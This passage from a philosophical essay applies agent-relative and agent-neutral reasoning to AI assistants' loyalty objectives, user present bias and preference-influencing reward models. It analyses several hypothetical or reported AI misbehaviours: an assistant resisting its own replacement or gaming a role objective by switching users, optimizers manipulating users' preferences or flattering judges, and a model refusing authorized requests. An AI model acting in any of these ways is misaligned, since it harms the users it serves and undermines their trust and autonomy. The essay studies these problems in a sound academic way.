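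McMahan supports the account by considering when death is worst. If death is bad in proportion to the good life that someone loses, it is worst immediately after she begins to exist, so a fetus loses more by dying than a child or a young adult does. He finds this deeply implausible. On his account, a fetus has at most a weak interest in its future because it has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would become.

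*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* objects that this kind of discounting would give people less reason to improve themselves. An addict may change so much by recovering that she is less connected to the later self who benefits. But she would keep many of her memories and attachments, and McMahan also counts the continuity of her brain, so the discount might be small compared with what she gains.

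Time-relative interests are easy to confuse with time-relative reasons. The discount isn't for time itself. If Ann spent a century unconscious in a deep freeze, she could wake up with all her psychological connections intact, whereas a brain injury tomorrow could destroy most of them. And although Ann's interests change, a helper's ultimate aim need not change with them. Compare two rules:

(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [the interests Ann has at t are satisfied])

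(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [the interests Ann has at any time are satisfied])

Both rules can use McMahan's account of interests. Only the first is time-relative, because under it a helper should serve Ann's Monday interests on Monday and her Thursday interests on Thursday. Under the second, a helper has the same aim every day but needs some way to resolve conflicts between Ann's earlier and later interests.

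McMahan counts future interests as well as present ones. A fetus has at most a weak interest in avoiding an injury that will make its later life worse, but the injury may frustrate strong interests that the person will have for decades. He thinks this explains why some prenatal injuries are wrong. He now believes this explanation fails when an injury changes someone's life so much that she comes to care about different people and projects, since the interests she actually develops may then be well satisfied.

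He also treats suffering differently from other harms and benefits. If something were about to erase all of Ann's memories, beliefs and desires while her brain stayed conscious, he thinks it would still be rational for her to fear torture immediately afterwards. He also thinks the strength of someone's interests matters less morally for preventing suffering than for providing benefits. So if Ann at fifty has little self-interested reason to care about the pleasures she might have after developing severe dementia, it doesn't follow that her carers may neglect her pain at eighty-five, because she will have a strong interest in relief then, whatever her interest in it was at fifty.

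## "Promote my user's welfare": relative to the assistant or to the user?

Ann's carers act on her behalf, and an AI assistant whose job is to promote its user's welfare would do much the same. Suppose that assistants 1 and 2 serve Alice, and that assistant 3 serves Bob. The company that runs them could write their objective in at least four ways:

- *Named objective:* promote Alice's welfare.
- *Role objective:* promote your user's welfare.
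- *Conditional objective:* for any person you serve, promote that person's welfare.
- *Ranking objective:* bring about whatever comes highest in the ranking of outcomes that belongs to the person you serve.

Watching assistant 1 may not tell us which objective it has. Suppose it books Alice a cheaper flight. Its reason could be that this saves Alice $100 or that this saves its user $100, and these seem to be the same fact in different words. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a reason is agent-relative if we can't fully state it without a pronoun that refers back to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't help people who think reasons are simply facts, because they can always replace the pronoun with a name. So we have to look at the general rule behind the booking and ask what aim it gives other assistants.

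### Running the tests on each wording

To keep the formulas short, let "x should promote [...]" mean that x should go as far as x can towards making it true that [...]. The named objective is then:

(x)(x should promote [Alice does as well as possible])

The brackets contain no x, and all three assistants, including Bob's, have the same aim. The objective is agent-neutral for the same reason that the rule about the Supreme Leader is.

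This may seem odd, since a company would presumably give this instruction only to Alice's assistants. Cullity separates two criteria. The first is whether everyone has the reason or only some agents do, and the second is whether the content of the reason refers to the agent who has it. If only assistant 1 is instructed to promote Alice's welfare, its reason is relative by the first criterion and neutral by the second. We therefore need to specify whether we are classifying a single instruction or the company's whole policy. If the company gives every assistant the name of its own user, its policy is the role objective, even though each instruction identifies the user only by name.

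The role objective is:

(x)(x should promote [(y)(if x serves y, then y does as well as possible)])

This has the same form as Hammerton's version of the rule to maximize the well-being of one's friends. The x in the brackets can't be eliminated, and assistant 1 aims for Alice to do well while assistant 3 aims for Bob to do well. Both tests therefore classify the objective as agent-relative.

The conditional objective contains the same words in a different order:

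(x)(p)(if x serves p, then x should promote [p does as well as possible])

The brackets now contain only p, so the objective is neutral by the variable test. But p has to be Alice if x is assistant 1 and Bob if x is assistant 3. The two assistants still have different aims, so the objective is relative by Parfit's same-aim test.

The ranking objective depends on which ranking counts as Alice's. That ranking could order outcomes by how good they are *for* her, which makes the ranking objective the same as the role objective, or by how good they are *relative to* her. Suppose Alice rightly cares more about her daughter's education than about her own comfort. An assistant that follows the ranking relative to Alice will help her pay the school fees, even if that makes her own life slightly worse.

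| Objective | Assistant 1's aim | Assistant 3's aim | Variable test | Same-aim test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| named | Alice does well | Alice does well | neutral | neutral |
| role | Alice does well | Bob does well | relative | relative |
| conditional | Alice does well | Bob does well | neutral | relative |
| ranking | what ranks highest for Alice | what ranks highest for Bob | relative | relative |

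### Conditions outside the brackets

The tests disagree about the conditional objective because of where the condition "x serves p" appears. Conditions have caused trouble for the variable test before. Portmore argued that McNaughton and Rawling's formalization cannot accommodate a distinction between two types of conditional obligation, and he suggested a revision (*McNaughton and Rawling on the Agent-relative/Agent-neutral Distinction*, 2001).

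Moving every condition inside the brackets would make the tests agree. Hammerton's version of the test seems to require this, since he puts nothing between "for every agent x" and "x must". The conditional objective then becomes the role objective and counts as relative. But the rule that if x is a doctor, x should promote [there is as little disease as possible] then counts as relative too, although all doctors have the same aim. With the condition inside, the brackets contain "if x is a doctor, there is as little disease as possible", and we can't remove this x without extending the duty to people who aren't doctors.

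It seems better to compare agents who meet the condition. All doctors get the same aim, so "x is a doctor" determines only *who* has the aim. Assistants 1 and 3 both serve somebody but get different aims, so "x serves p" determines *which* aim they have. A condition can stay outside the brackets if everyone who meets it gets the same aim. Otherwise, it belongs inside. With this amendment, the variable test agrees with the same-aim test about both doctors and assistants.

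Someone could object that serving Alice is only an *enabler*, a fact that allows another fact to be a reason without being part of that reason. On this view, assistant 1's whole reason to book the flight is that it benefits Alice, which doesn't refer to the assistant. Philosophers have said something similar about ability. An agent can have a reason to do something only if she is able to do it, but this doesn't make every reason agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to explain why: we can treat the reference to the agent's ability as trivial, or treat ability as an enabler.

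But every reason for action requires ability, whereas equally able agents can have different reasons because only some of them serve Alice. Assistant 3 might be just as able to book Alice's flight, but its objective would still give it no reason to do so. Even if we call service an enabler, the assistants have different aims. We should expect some disagreement between tests because, as Rønnow-Rasmussen notes, philosophers apply the distinction to different things: Parfit applies it to theories and the aims they give people, and McNaughton and Rawling apply it to rules and reasons.

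The role and conditional objectives can also lead to different conduct if an assistant can influence whom it serves. Suppose Alice is struggling and Carol is already thriving. Assistant 1 could satisfy the role objective, as the formula states it, by getting itself reassigned to Carol, because "my user does as well as possible" would then be closer to true. It could even satisfy the objective by having no user at all. Similarly, someone could satisfy Hammerton's formula for friendship by dropping her unhappy friends. Under the conditional objective, assistant 1's aim while it serves Alice is that *Alice* does well, and leaving her for Carol doesn't further that aim. A company would surely intend the conditional objective, so from here on "your user" means the person the assistant is serving when it acts.

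### Why Alice's assistants share one aim

Let s(x) be the person assistant x serves, and suppose for now that each assistant serves exactly one person. Suppose also that x takes over that person's ranking of outcomes:

X ranks above Y for assistant x if and only if X ranks above Y for s(x).

Two assistants that serve the same person must rank outcomes the same way. Assistants 1 and 2 both serve Alice, so they agree about every pair of outcomes.

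Rankings sometimes differ between users. If a flight has one seat left, it may be better for Alice if she gets it and better for Bob if he does. Assistants 1 and 3 then rank the outcomes differently, so the objective is agent-relative in what Hammerton calls the strong sense. But the assistant's identity matters only because it determines who the beneficiary is. Once we know that an assistant serves Alice, we learn nothing more about its aim by finding out which of her assistants it is.

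So the objective is relative to the assistant, but only through the user. We can call it beneficiary-relative, like the aims of the orphans' guardians. Neither Parfit nor Hammerton discusses AI assistants in the works considered here, and this result is an inference from their tests. We can check it by changing who serves whom:

| Change | Aim under the named objective | Aim under the role objective |
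|---|---|---|
| assistant 2 takes over all of assistant 1's work for Alice | Alice's welfare, as before | Alice's welfare, as before |
| assistant 1 stops serving Alice and serves Bob | still Alice's welfare | now Bob's welfare |
| assistants 1 and 2 both serve Alice | both have the aim of Alice's welfare | both have the aim of Alice's welfare |
| assistant 1 serves both Alice and Bob | Alice's welfare only | both people's welfare, with no rule for combining them |

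When assistant 1 moves from Alice to Bob, its aim changes from promoting Alice's welfare to promoting Bob's. The role objective is therefore also time-relative, like a doctor's duty to her present patients. But we might not want Alice's claims on the assistant to lapse completely, since it may have learned a great deal about her. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King 2026) points out that under agency law, a lawyer who uses information from representing one client to benefit another breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the first client isn't harmed. To match this, assistant 1 would need a lasting restriction on using former users' information to benefit others, in addition to the aim of promoting its present user's welfare.

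When assistant 1 serves both Alice and Bob, s(x) no longer picks out one person. The assistant needs a way to combine two rankings, such as giving each person's welfare equal weight. Another assistant that serves the same two people with the same weights will still share its aim. The aim is then relative to the whole group of beneficiaries and their weights.

This case is more common than it may look, because it depends on what we count as an assistant. A company typically trains one model and runs many copies of it at once. "The assistant" could mean the model, which may serve millions of people, or the copy handling Alice's request, which may serve only her. The role objective is convenient for the company because it can give every copy the same sentence, "promote your user's welfare", and each copy can still have a different beneficiary. With named objectives, the company has to put a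 different user's name in each copy's objective.

### When it matters which assistant acts

Some objectives for assistants depend on more than who the user is. We can test whether an objective does by giving two assistants the same user and checking whether their aims still differ.

Suppose Alice's welfare will be 60 if assistant 1 continues to serve her and 75 if it hands her over to assistant 2. If its aim is that Alice does as well as possible, it should recommend the change. But compare an objective modelled on the duty to care for one's own children:

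(x)(x should act such that [(y)(if x serves y, then x looks after y)])

This objective gives assistant 1 the aim that *assistant 1* looks after Alice and assistant 2 the aim that *assistant 2* does, so their aims differ even though they have the same user. Assistant 1 now has no reason under this objective to recommend its own replacement, and it might even have a reason to prevent it.

Parents seem to have a duty of this second kind. A mother shouldn't give her son to another couple just because they would raise him slightly better, and part of what she owes him is to raise him herself. But a doctor should usually refer a patient to a specialist who would treat her better. An assistant seems closer to a doctor, at least if Alice has no particular attachment to it. A company that wants to keep its customers has a motive to prefer the parental version, so it is worth checking which version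 the company's wording implies.

In the other test, assistant 2 is faulty and will deceive Alice five times about her savings unless assistant 1 deceives her once. All six deceptions would be equally harmful, and assistant 1 can't warn her in time. If only Alice's welfare matters, assistant 1 should deceive her, because one deception would harm her less than five. If assistant 1 instead has a constraint against ever deceiving its user, it must refuse.

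Under the constraint, each of Alice's assistants aims not to deceive her itself, so their aims differ even though they have the same user. A company could combine the constraint with the welfare objective by ranking any deception of the user by x as worse than any number of deceptions of her by others, and otherwise ranking outcomes by her welfare. This ranking depends directly on x as well as on s(x), so Alice's assistants no longer share one aim.

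It isn't obvious why an assistant should have this constraint. The usual complaint on behalf of the victim is weak here, since Alice gains if assistant 1 deceives her. Hammerton complains on Alfred's behalf that it may be unfair to make him do something wrong because of how others will behave. That complaint is harder to make for an assistant. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) presume that an AI system has no interests of its own, such as pay or pride. If they are right, there is nobody on the assistant's side to be treated unfairly.

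A better argument concerns Alice's trust. If she knows that assistant 1 will deceive her whenever it predicts that this will reduce deception overall, she has less reason to believe anything it tells her. Assistant 1 may also be wrong about what assistant 2 will do. So even a designer who cares only about Alice's welfare could have a good reason to give her assistants a strict constraint. The constraint is the designer's means of protecting Alice, but it is an ultimate aim in the rule the assistants follow, which makes that rule directly relative to the assistant.

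### The view that this is an ordinary special duty

Someone might object that none of this requires a new category, because the assistants have a special duty like the ones people have to their relatives and friends. In Hammerton's example, Sita's mother is drowning. If Sita has a brother, he should rank the outcomes as she does, because the drowning woman is his mother too. The only fact about each sibling that affects their ranking is whose child they are. If a brother and sister can share an aim without a special term for it, so can Alice's two assistants.

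This objection is right about the main point. Since s(x) depends on x, relativity to the beneficiary is a kind of agent-relativity, not a third basic kind alongside relativity to agents and to times.

But calling the objective a special duty does not settle the questions about handing over and deception, because special duties can take either form. Under a rule that each person must maximize the well-being of her friends, two people with exactly the same friends have the same aim. The two parents of one child have different aims under a rule that each person must care for her own children, because either could care for the child while the other neglects it. The term "beneficiary-relative" is still useful because it fits the rule about friends but not the rule about children.

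### Whose ranking a loyal assistant follows

Most proposals for AI systems that serve their users use the word "loyalty" instead of "welfare". Aguirre and colleagues, writing when the main examples were voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, call an AI system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimize conflicts of interest, be transparent about any that remain, and prioritize its users' interests. The user in their criteria is whoever is using the system, so loyalty in this sense is a role objective.

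It is less clear which ranking Aguirre and colleagues have in mind. They write that the end-user's well-being could be "absolutely paramount", which suggests a ranking of what is good for the user. But they also discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged to have dinner with the secretary-general on the same night as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife, and his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, and so would give weight to other people because the user does. That suggests a ranking relative to the user, which can put other people's interests above the user's own.

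They recognize that this won't restrain users with bad values, and suggest that some assistants could have a required minimum weight for other people's interests. This adds an agent-neutral element. To see how, suppose that an assistant counts its user's welfare fully and everyone else's at a weight w. Then:

user's welfare + w × others' welfare = (1 − w) × user's welfare + w × everyone's welfare

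The last part, everyone's welfare, is the same for all assistants. Suppose delaying the plane would benefit a selfish user by 5 units and reduce other people's welfare by 100 in total. With w at 0, the delay is worth 5, so the assistant arranges it. With a minimum w of 0.1, the delay is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the assistant doesn't. Different users' assistants still have different aims, but they disagree less as w rises, and if w is 1 they all have the same aim.

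In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai cite a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind as using "loyalty" to mean how closely an AI is aligned with a specific user's goals. Those goals may differ from the user's welfare, since Alice can have goals that are bad for her. Riedl and Desai add that loyalty and alignment are not the same, because a third party is often involved, the company that deploys the assistant. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and buys it for $450 because the company has a deal with the first seller.

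In the notation, such an assistant partly follows the company's ranking. If all the company's assistants followed that ranking completely, they would share one aim, and replacing Alice with Bob would not change it. They would still advise users differently, because different steps would make money from different people. So an assistant that gives Alice and Bob different advice isn't necessarily loyal to either. To judge its loyalty, we have to look at cases where the user's interests conflict with the company's, as they do over the $25.

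### Loyalty as a duty of the company

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, a collaboration with Consumer Reports, aims for AI agents to act "in the consumer's best interests". This is also a role objective. But the project page's general explanation of the duty of loyalty describes directors, officers and employees, who have to put their company's interests above their own. To apply this duty to assistants, we have to change the beneficiary from the company to the user, because an assistant loyal in exactly the way an employee is would serve the company that made it.

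Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent recommends the one that serves him best, while a disloyal one might recommend whichever earns its provider the highest commission. The example names Bob, but the duty behind it is general and requires the agent's *provider* to put the user's interests first within the scope of their relationship.

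Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the duty should fall on developers and deployers, because software has no legal personhood, so nobody could enforce a duty against it, and it has no assets to pay for a breach. On their view, x in the formulas stands for companies instead of assistants. A company usually has many users, so its position resembles that of one assistant that serves both Alice and Bob. The company can't escape a conflict between two users by pointing out that each had a separate copy of the software.

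They also limit the duty to the user's best interests "within the scope of the delegated task". This could undermine the result that Alice's assistants share one aim. Suppose one company's assistant books her travel and another's manages her medical appointments. On one interpretation, the limit applies to their aims, so the travel assistant aims only to make Alice's trips go well. The two assistants then have different aims even though they serve the same person, because assistants share an aim only if they have the same user and the same task. On another interpretation, the limit applies only to what each assistant may *do*, and both aim to promote Alice's interests as a whole.

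The difference matters if the cheapest flight would make Alice miss a hospital appointment. If the limit applies to aims, the travel assistant has no reason to mention the appointment unless it affects the trip. If the limit applies only to actions, the assistant must not reschedule the appointment, but it should warn her about the clash. Most users would probably want the warning. The brief is mainly about conflicts of interest, and its wording does not settle which reading is correct.

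Several proposals also constrain the company's own conduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers and deployers to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, and not to steer users towards their own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They also describe the AI AGENT Act, Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft from June 2026, which would prohibit agents from behaviour that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user". Such a prohibition does not require anyone to promote a user's welfare. If we read it as a constraint, it also forbids a company to exploit Alice once to stop five competitors from exploiting her, so companies that serve the same person have different aims.

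*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood 2026), a report for the Loyal Agents project, turns loyalty into contractual terms that people can test. The provider promises to be loyal to the user's "authorized objectives", and a separate file records what she has authorized, such as spending limits and approved vendors. These objectives are narrower than her welfare, since Alice might benefit from something she has not authorized. The provider also promises that vendors' payments will not influence a recommendation without disclosure, which is again a constraint on what the provider itself does.

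Greenwood tested the approach by giving such a contract and 47 scenarios to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. A language model acting as the final judge passed GPT-4o mini's responses in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini turned down requests it had the authority to carry out, which shows that reading a user's authorization narrowly can get in the way of serving her. The results provide little evidence about divided loyalty, because only three scenarios were checked for whether vendors' payments had influenced a decision, and GPT-4o mini passed all three.

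### Loyalty to a person and to an office

An AI system can also be loyal to someone who isn't its user. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* allows the object of loyalty to be an individual, an organization or a role, such as president of the United States.

Loyalty to the president is easy to confuse with the role objective, because the beneficiary can change in both cases. A system loyal to the office starts serving a new president when one takes office, unlike a system loyal to the old president as an individual. But "promote the president's interests" gives every system the same aim at any one time, whomever it works for, so it is agent-neutral, like the rule about the miners. It is also time-relative if it means whoever is president at the time of acting. "Promote my user's interests" gives different systems different aims on the same day. Showing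 that an objective is agent-relative therefore requires comparing two systems at the same time, not just seeing the aim change when the beneficiary is replaced.

The essay also distinguishes serving someone's interests from merely sharing them. Suppose Alice cares about animal welfare. One system might have animal welfare as its own ultimate aim, which happens to suit Alice. Another might aim to advance Alice's interests, and help animals because her interests include their welfare. The essay counts only the second system as loyal to her. If Alice stops caring about animals, the system that merely shared her concern will keep helping them. What the loyal system should do then depends on whether it serves her current interests or those she has had over her whole life.

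## Serving the user's present aims or the user's interests over a lifetime

People don't have to change their deepest concerns for this choice to matter. It also comes up when Alice asks for something today that she planned yesterday to do without. An assistant that serves her could have any of three targets:

- *Present wants:* give her, at each moment, what she wants at that moment.
- *Present plans:* bring about what she now wants for her future, including how she wants the assistant to treat her later requests.
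- *Lifetime interests:* do what makes her life as a whole go best, counting all times equally.

Parfit's present-aim theory doesn't separate what a user requests now from what she has planned for later, because her present desires include desires about her future. But an assistant may have to choose between them when Alice's request conflicts with a plan she made earlier.

### An impatient user

Suppose Alice counts a benefit at full value if she gets it today and at half value if she gets it on any later day. On Monday, she can have 10 units at once or 15 on Tuesday. The 15 units are worth only 7.5 to her on Monday, so she takes the 10. But on Sunday, when both benefits were in the future, the 10 units were worth 5 to her and the 15 were worth 7.5, so she preferred to wait for the 15.

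People often plan to wait for a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it comes within reach. Economists call this *present bias*, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that it is common.

If Alice gets only one offer, an assistant that serves her present wants will get her the 10 on Monday, and one that serves her lifetime interests will have her wait. To see which choices fit her present plans, suppose she gets the same offer every day from Monday to Friday. The table shows the total benefit from each of three policies and how much each policy is worth to her on Sunday and on Monday.

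| Policy | Total benefit | Worth on Sunday | Worth on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the 10 every day | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| take Monday's 10, then wait every time | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| wait every time | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

An assistant that serves present wants gives Alice the 10 every day, for a total of 50. Her plan on Monday is to take the 10 now and be patient from Tuesday, which yields 70. Her lifetime interests favour waiting every time, which yields 75.

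The plan helps only if the assistant holds her to it. If it asks her again each morning, she will always say she wants to start waiting tomorrow, and she will end up with 50.

All this assumes that the units measure how much good each benefit does Alice. If her rent is due on Monday, a smaller sum that day might do her more good than a larger one on Tuesday. Counting all times equally would then favour taking the smaller sum.

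### When the assistant acts and whose preferences it uses

The day on which an assistant acts need not be the day whose preferences it follows. In the case of the single offer, there are four possibilities:

| The assistant acts on | It follows Alice's preferences of | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | locks the 10 away so that she will wait |
| Sunday | Monday | makes sure the 10 will be available |
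| Monday | Sunday | refuses to release the 10 |
| Monday | Monday | hands over the 10 |

"Do what Alice wants at the time you act" is time-relative, because on Sunday the assistant aims for her to wait and on Monday it aims for her to have the 10. "Do what Alice wanted on Sunday" is time-neutral, because it gives the assistant the same aim every day. A rule can name a particular day and still be time-neutral, as does the rule that nobody may kill on 1 January 2030.

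So an objective can be time-neutral without treating all of Alice's life equally. An assistant that spent her whole life following the preferences she had at twenty would be time-neutral in this sense, and few people would want one. Serving her lifetime interests is also time-neutral, but it doesn't give special authority to the preferences she has on any particular day.

In the example so far, Alice changes her mind only about timing, and the assistant doesn't affect how impatient she is. In practice, people also change their minds about what is worth having, and their assistants may be part of the reason.

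### A model in which the assistant can change the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, it may soothe her until she eats badly without guilt. She will then be happy with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

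The standard mathematical model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The system looks for a policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward for a given step never changes, so the model assumes that the user always evaluates things the same way.

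Carroll and colleagues replace this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s when the user is in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′
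- R(θ, s, a, s′), the reward that a user in cognitive state θ assigns to the step from s to s′ by action a

The fourth part lets the system's actions change the user. The fifth lets her evaluate the same step differently before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state she could reach. The designer then has to decide which state's evaluation counts, and would still have to do so if the user's cognitive state were treated as one more fact about the world.

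They say a policy *influences* the user if her reward functions develop differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

### Eight objectives and their incentives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Incentive to influence the user |
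|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | at each step, the user as she is then | make her easier to satisfy |
| final reward | the user as she is at the end, judging every step | win over her final self, whatever she thought before |
| initial reward | the user as she is at the start, judging every step | keep her as she was, or change her if her original goals require it |
| natural-shifts reward | the user as she would have become without the system | change her where those versions of her would favour the results |
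| constrained real-time reward | as for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | none, but the system may be able to do little or nothing |
| myopic reward | the user now, judging only the next step | use any influence that pays off at once |
| privileged reward | one evaluation that the designers consider correct | change her, perhaps even away from that evaluation |
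| ParetoUD | every cognitive state she could reach | only influence that all of them accept |

Present wants correspond roughly to real-time reward, and Alice's plans on a particular day to initial reward. Lifetime interests have no exact counterpart, but the closest is privileged reward, which uses the evaluation that the designers consider correct, in this case an account of welfare.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate real-time reward with a user who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if the system showed him some. The first showing scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system scores higher by converting him. They also prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where the system can permanently switch the user from one to the other. If the average reward he can get after the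 switch is even slightly higher than any he can get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs his initial objection, however strong.

Initial reward seems safer, since the system can't increase its reward by making the user easier to please later. But if the man already loves conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep him that way, and will draw him back if he loses interest. The system may also have to change someone to carry out his original wishes. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The system motivates him to become one, and he hates the life, scoring it at −10 per step. Since the reward depends only on his original ambition, the system keeps encouraging him to write.

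Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback, in which people compare responses after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why chatbots flatter people, since a response can win by changing the judge's mind, either through flattery or by hiding information. They acknowledge that they simplify when they match real training methods to their objectives.

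Making systems plan less far ahead can reduce the problem, because it rules out slow kinds of influence and gives other kinds too little time to be worthwhile. But it can also hide long-term harms. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may find that clickbait makes users stop trusting its recommendations.

### Asking every version of the user

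Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD for cases where nobody can say which version of the user has authority. It allows a policy only if every version she could become considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects ones for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Often, though, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

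The impatient user shows both the weakness and the appeal of this idea. Suppose we treat each day's Alice as a separate version of her, and assume that without help she always takes the 10. Monday's Alice then vetoes waiting on a single offer, because she values the 10 more. But with five offers, she values waiting every time at 37.5 and taking the 10 every time at 30. The Alice of every other day also prefers waiting every time, whether or not she still cares about benefits she has already had. So the assistant could present all five offers as one package, and every version of her would agree to wait. ParetoUD still wouldn't settle whether she should take the first 10, since Sunday's Alice wants to wait every time and Monday's wants to start waiting on Tuesday.

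Agreement of this kind will be rarer when people change their values. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics of the conspiracy example fits other stories in which the influence seems welcome. The numbers could, for instance, describe a girl who hates piano practice until she has learned to play. If so, no formula based only on the rewards can distinguish good influence from bad. This seems to be the model's most important lesson, because it means that designers must judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

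Carroll and colleagues note that a user in their model can evaluate actions but can't directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. Real people do have opinions about such changes, and those opinions could make this judgement easier. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, but not through subliminal advertising.

### A good assistant, or a good path for preferences

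Later work has mostly tried to supply this missing judgement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change or conflict. They propose aligning the assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that everyone with a stake has negotiated. This lets designers draw on what people already expect of human helpers, who often help acceptably without a general theory of changing selves, though it doesn't tell us whether to hand over Monday's 10.

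Kanwal and Tran propose Constructive Alignment, in which the target of alignment is how a user's preferences develop. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals that guide the choice of means, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All four can change, and using tools, including AI, helps form them. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The AI's actions affect both the world and the user's preferences, and the aim is for those preferences to develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, empowering and free of manipulation, and that she endorses on reflection.

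There is evidence that the way people are asked what they want can affect their answer. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. So an assistant that wants to follow Alice's plans can't simply rely on her answers. She might answer differently if asked whether she wants 10 today than if asked whether she wants to give up 5 to avoid waiting a day.

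The main difficulty with the proposal is that preferences formed in the wrong way can easily meet some of its conditions. The man who has come to love conspiracy theories may have coherent preferences and sincerely endorse them. To object to how he formed them, we have to rely on the conditions about manipulation and good information, and applying these requires the same judgement about acceptable influence that Carroll and colleagues found unavoidable. Constructive Alignment is probably better as a list of what to monitor than as an objective to maximize. A company that optimized the development of its users' values would also need much more power over them than one that booked their flights.

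### The Anchoring Problem

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she wants to become, and gives whatever advice it predicts will bring the two closer together.

Suppose Alice wants to be a strict vegetarian but has lapsed. A host offers her a meat dish and she asks her adviser what to do. When it reminds her of her vegetarianism, she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations:

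- The adviser's models of her were wrong.
- The models were right, but her values have since changed.
- The models are still right, and she is denying her values because living up to them is hard.

Lang calls the difficulty of choosing a reference point the *Anchoring Problem*. If the adviser "drops anchor" and holds Alice to the values she started with, it may ignore a real change in them. If it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever she says now, it may help her make excuses.

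Her words sometimes help, since "I never cared about that" suggests a faulty model and "I no longer care about that" suggests a change of values. But people making excuses say the same things. Lang's hardest example is a utilitarian who gives up the theory after hearing how much it would require him to donate. He may have discovered a good objection to utilitarianism, or he may not want to part with the money.

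Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can consistently value both. The lapsed vegetarian's conflict is different, because from the point of view she endorses, the taste of meat isn't a reason at all. Lang thinks the adviser should support the endorsed point of view by default, but not unconditionally, since the other one may be the start of a better outlook. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong.

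Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together, with both required to give reasons. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. It doesn't veto her choices, but it may decline to update its picture of her until she justifies the change. Lang adds that users can't be allowed to personalize the method for accepting changes, because the adviser would then have to use that method to decide whether to replace it.

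This seems right for someone who has asked for help in becoming a vegetarian. It is less attractive for a general assistant, because an adult doesn't have to justify to her software what she eats. It also risks rewarding people who are good at arguing, who may be especially good at making excuses. In a more modest version, the assistant would ask once whether Alice's plans have changed and then accept her answer.

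### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic uses a long document to train its Claude models and to describe how it wants them to behave. In this document, *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list five things to consider when helping someone. Three of them come close to the three targets:

- *Immediate desires* are what the person wants from this interaction, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally".
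- *Final goals* are the deeper objectives behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices.
- *Wellbeing* includes "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

The other two considerations are the unstated standards that a response should meet and the user's autonomy, her right to decide matters within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can express its concerns but should then try to fix it her way. Askell and colleagues want Claude to balance these considerations but give no formula for it.

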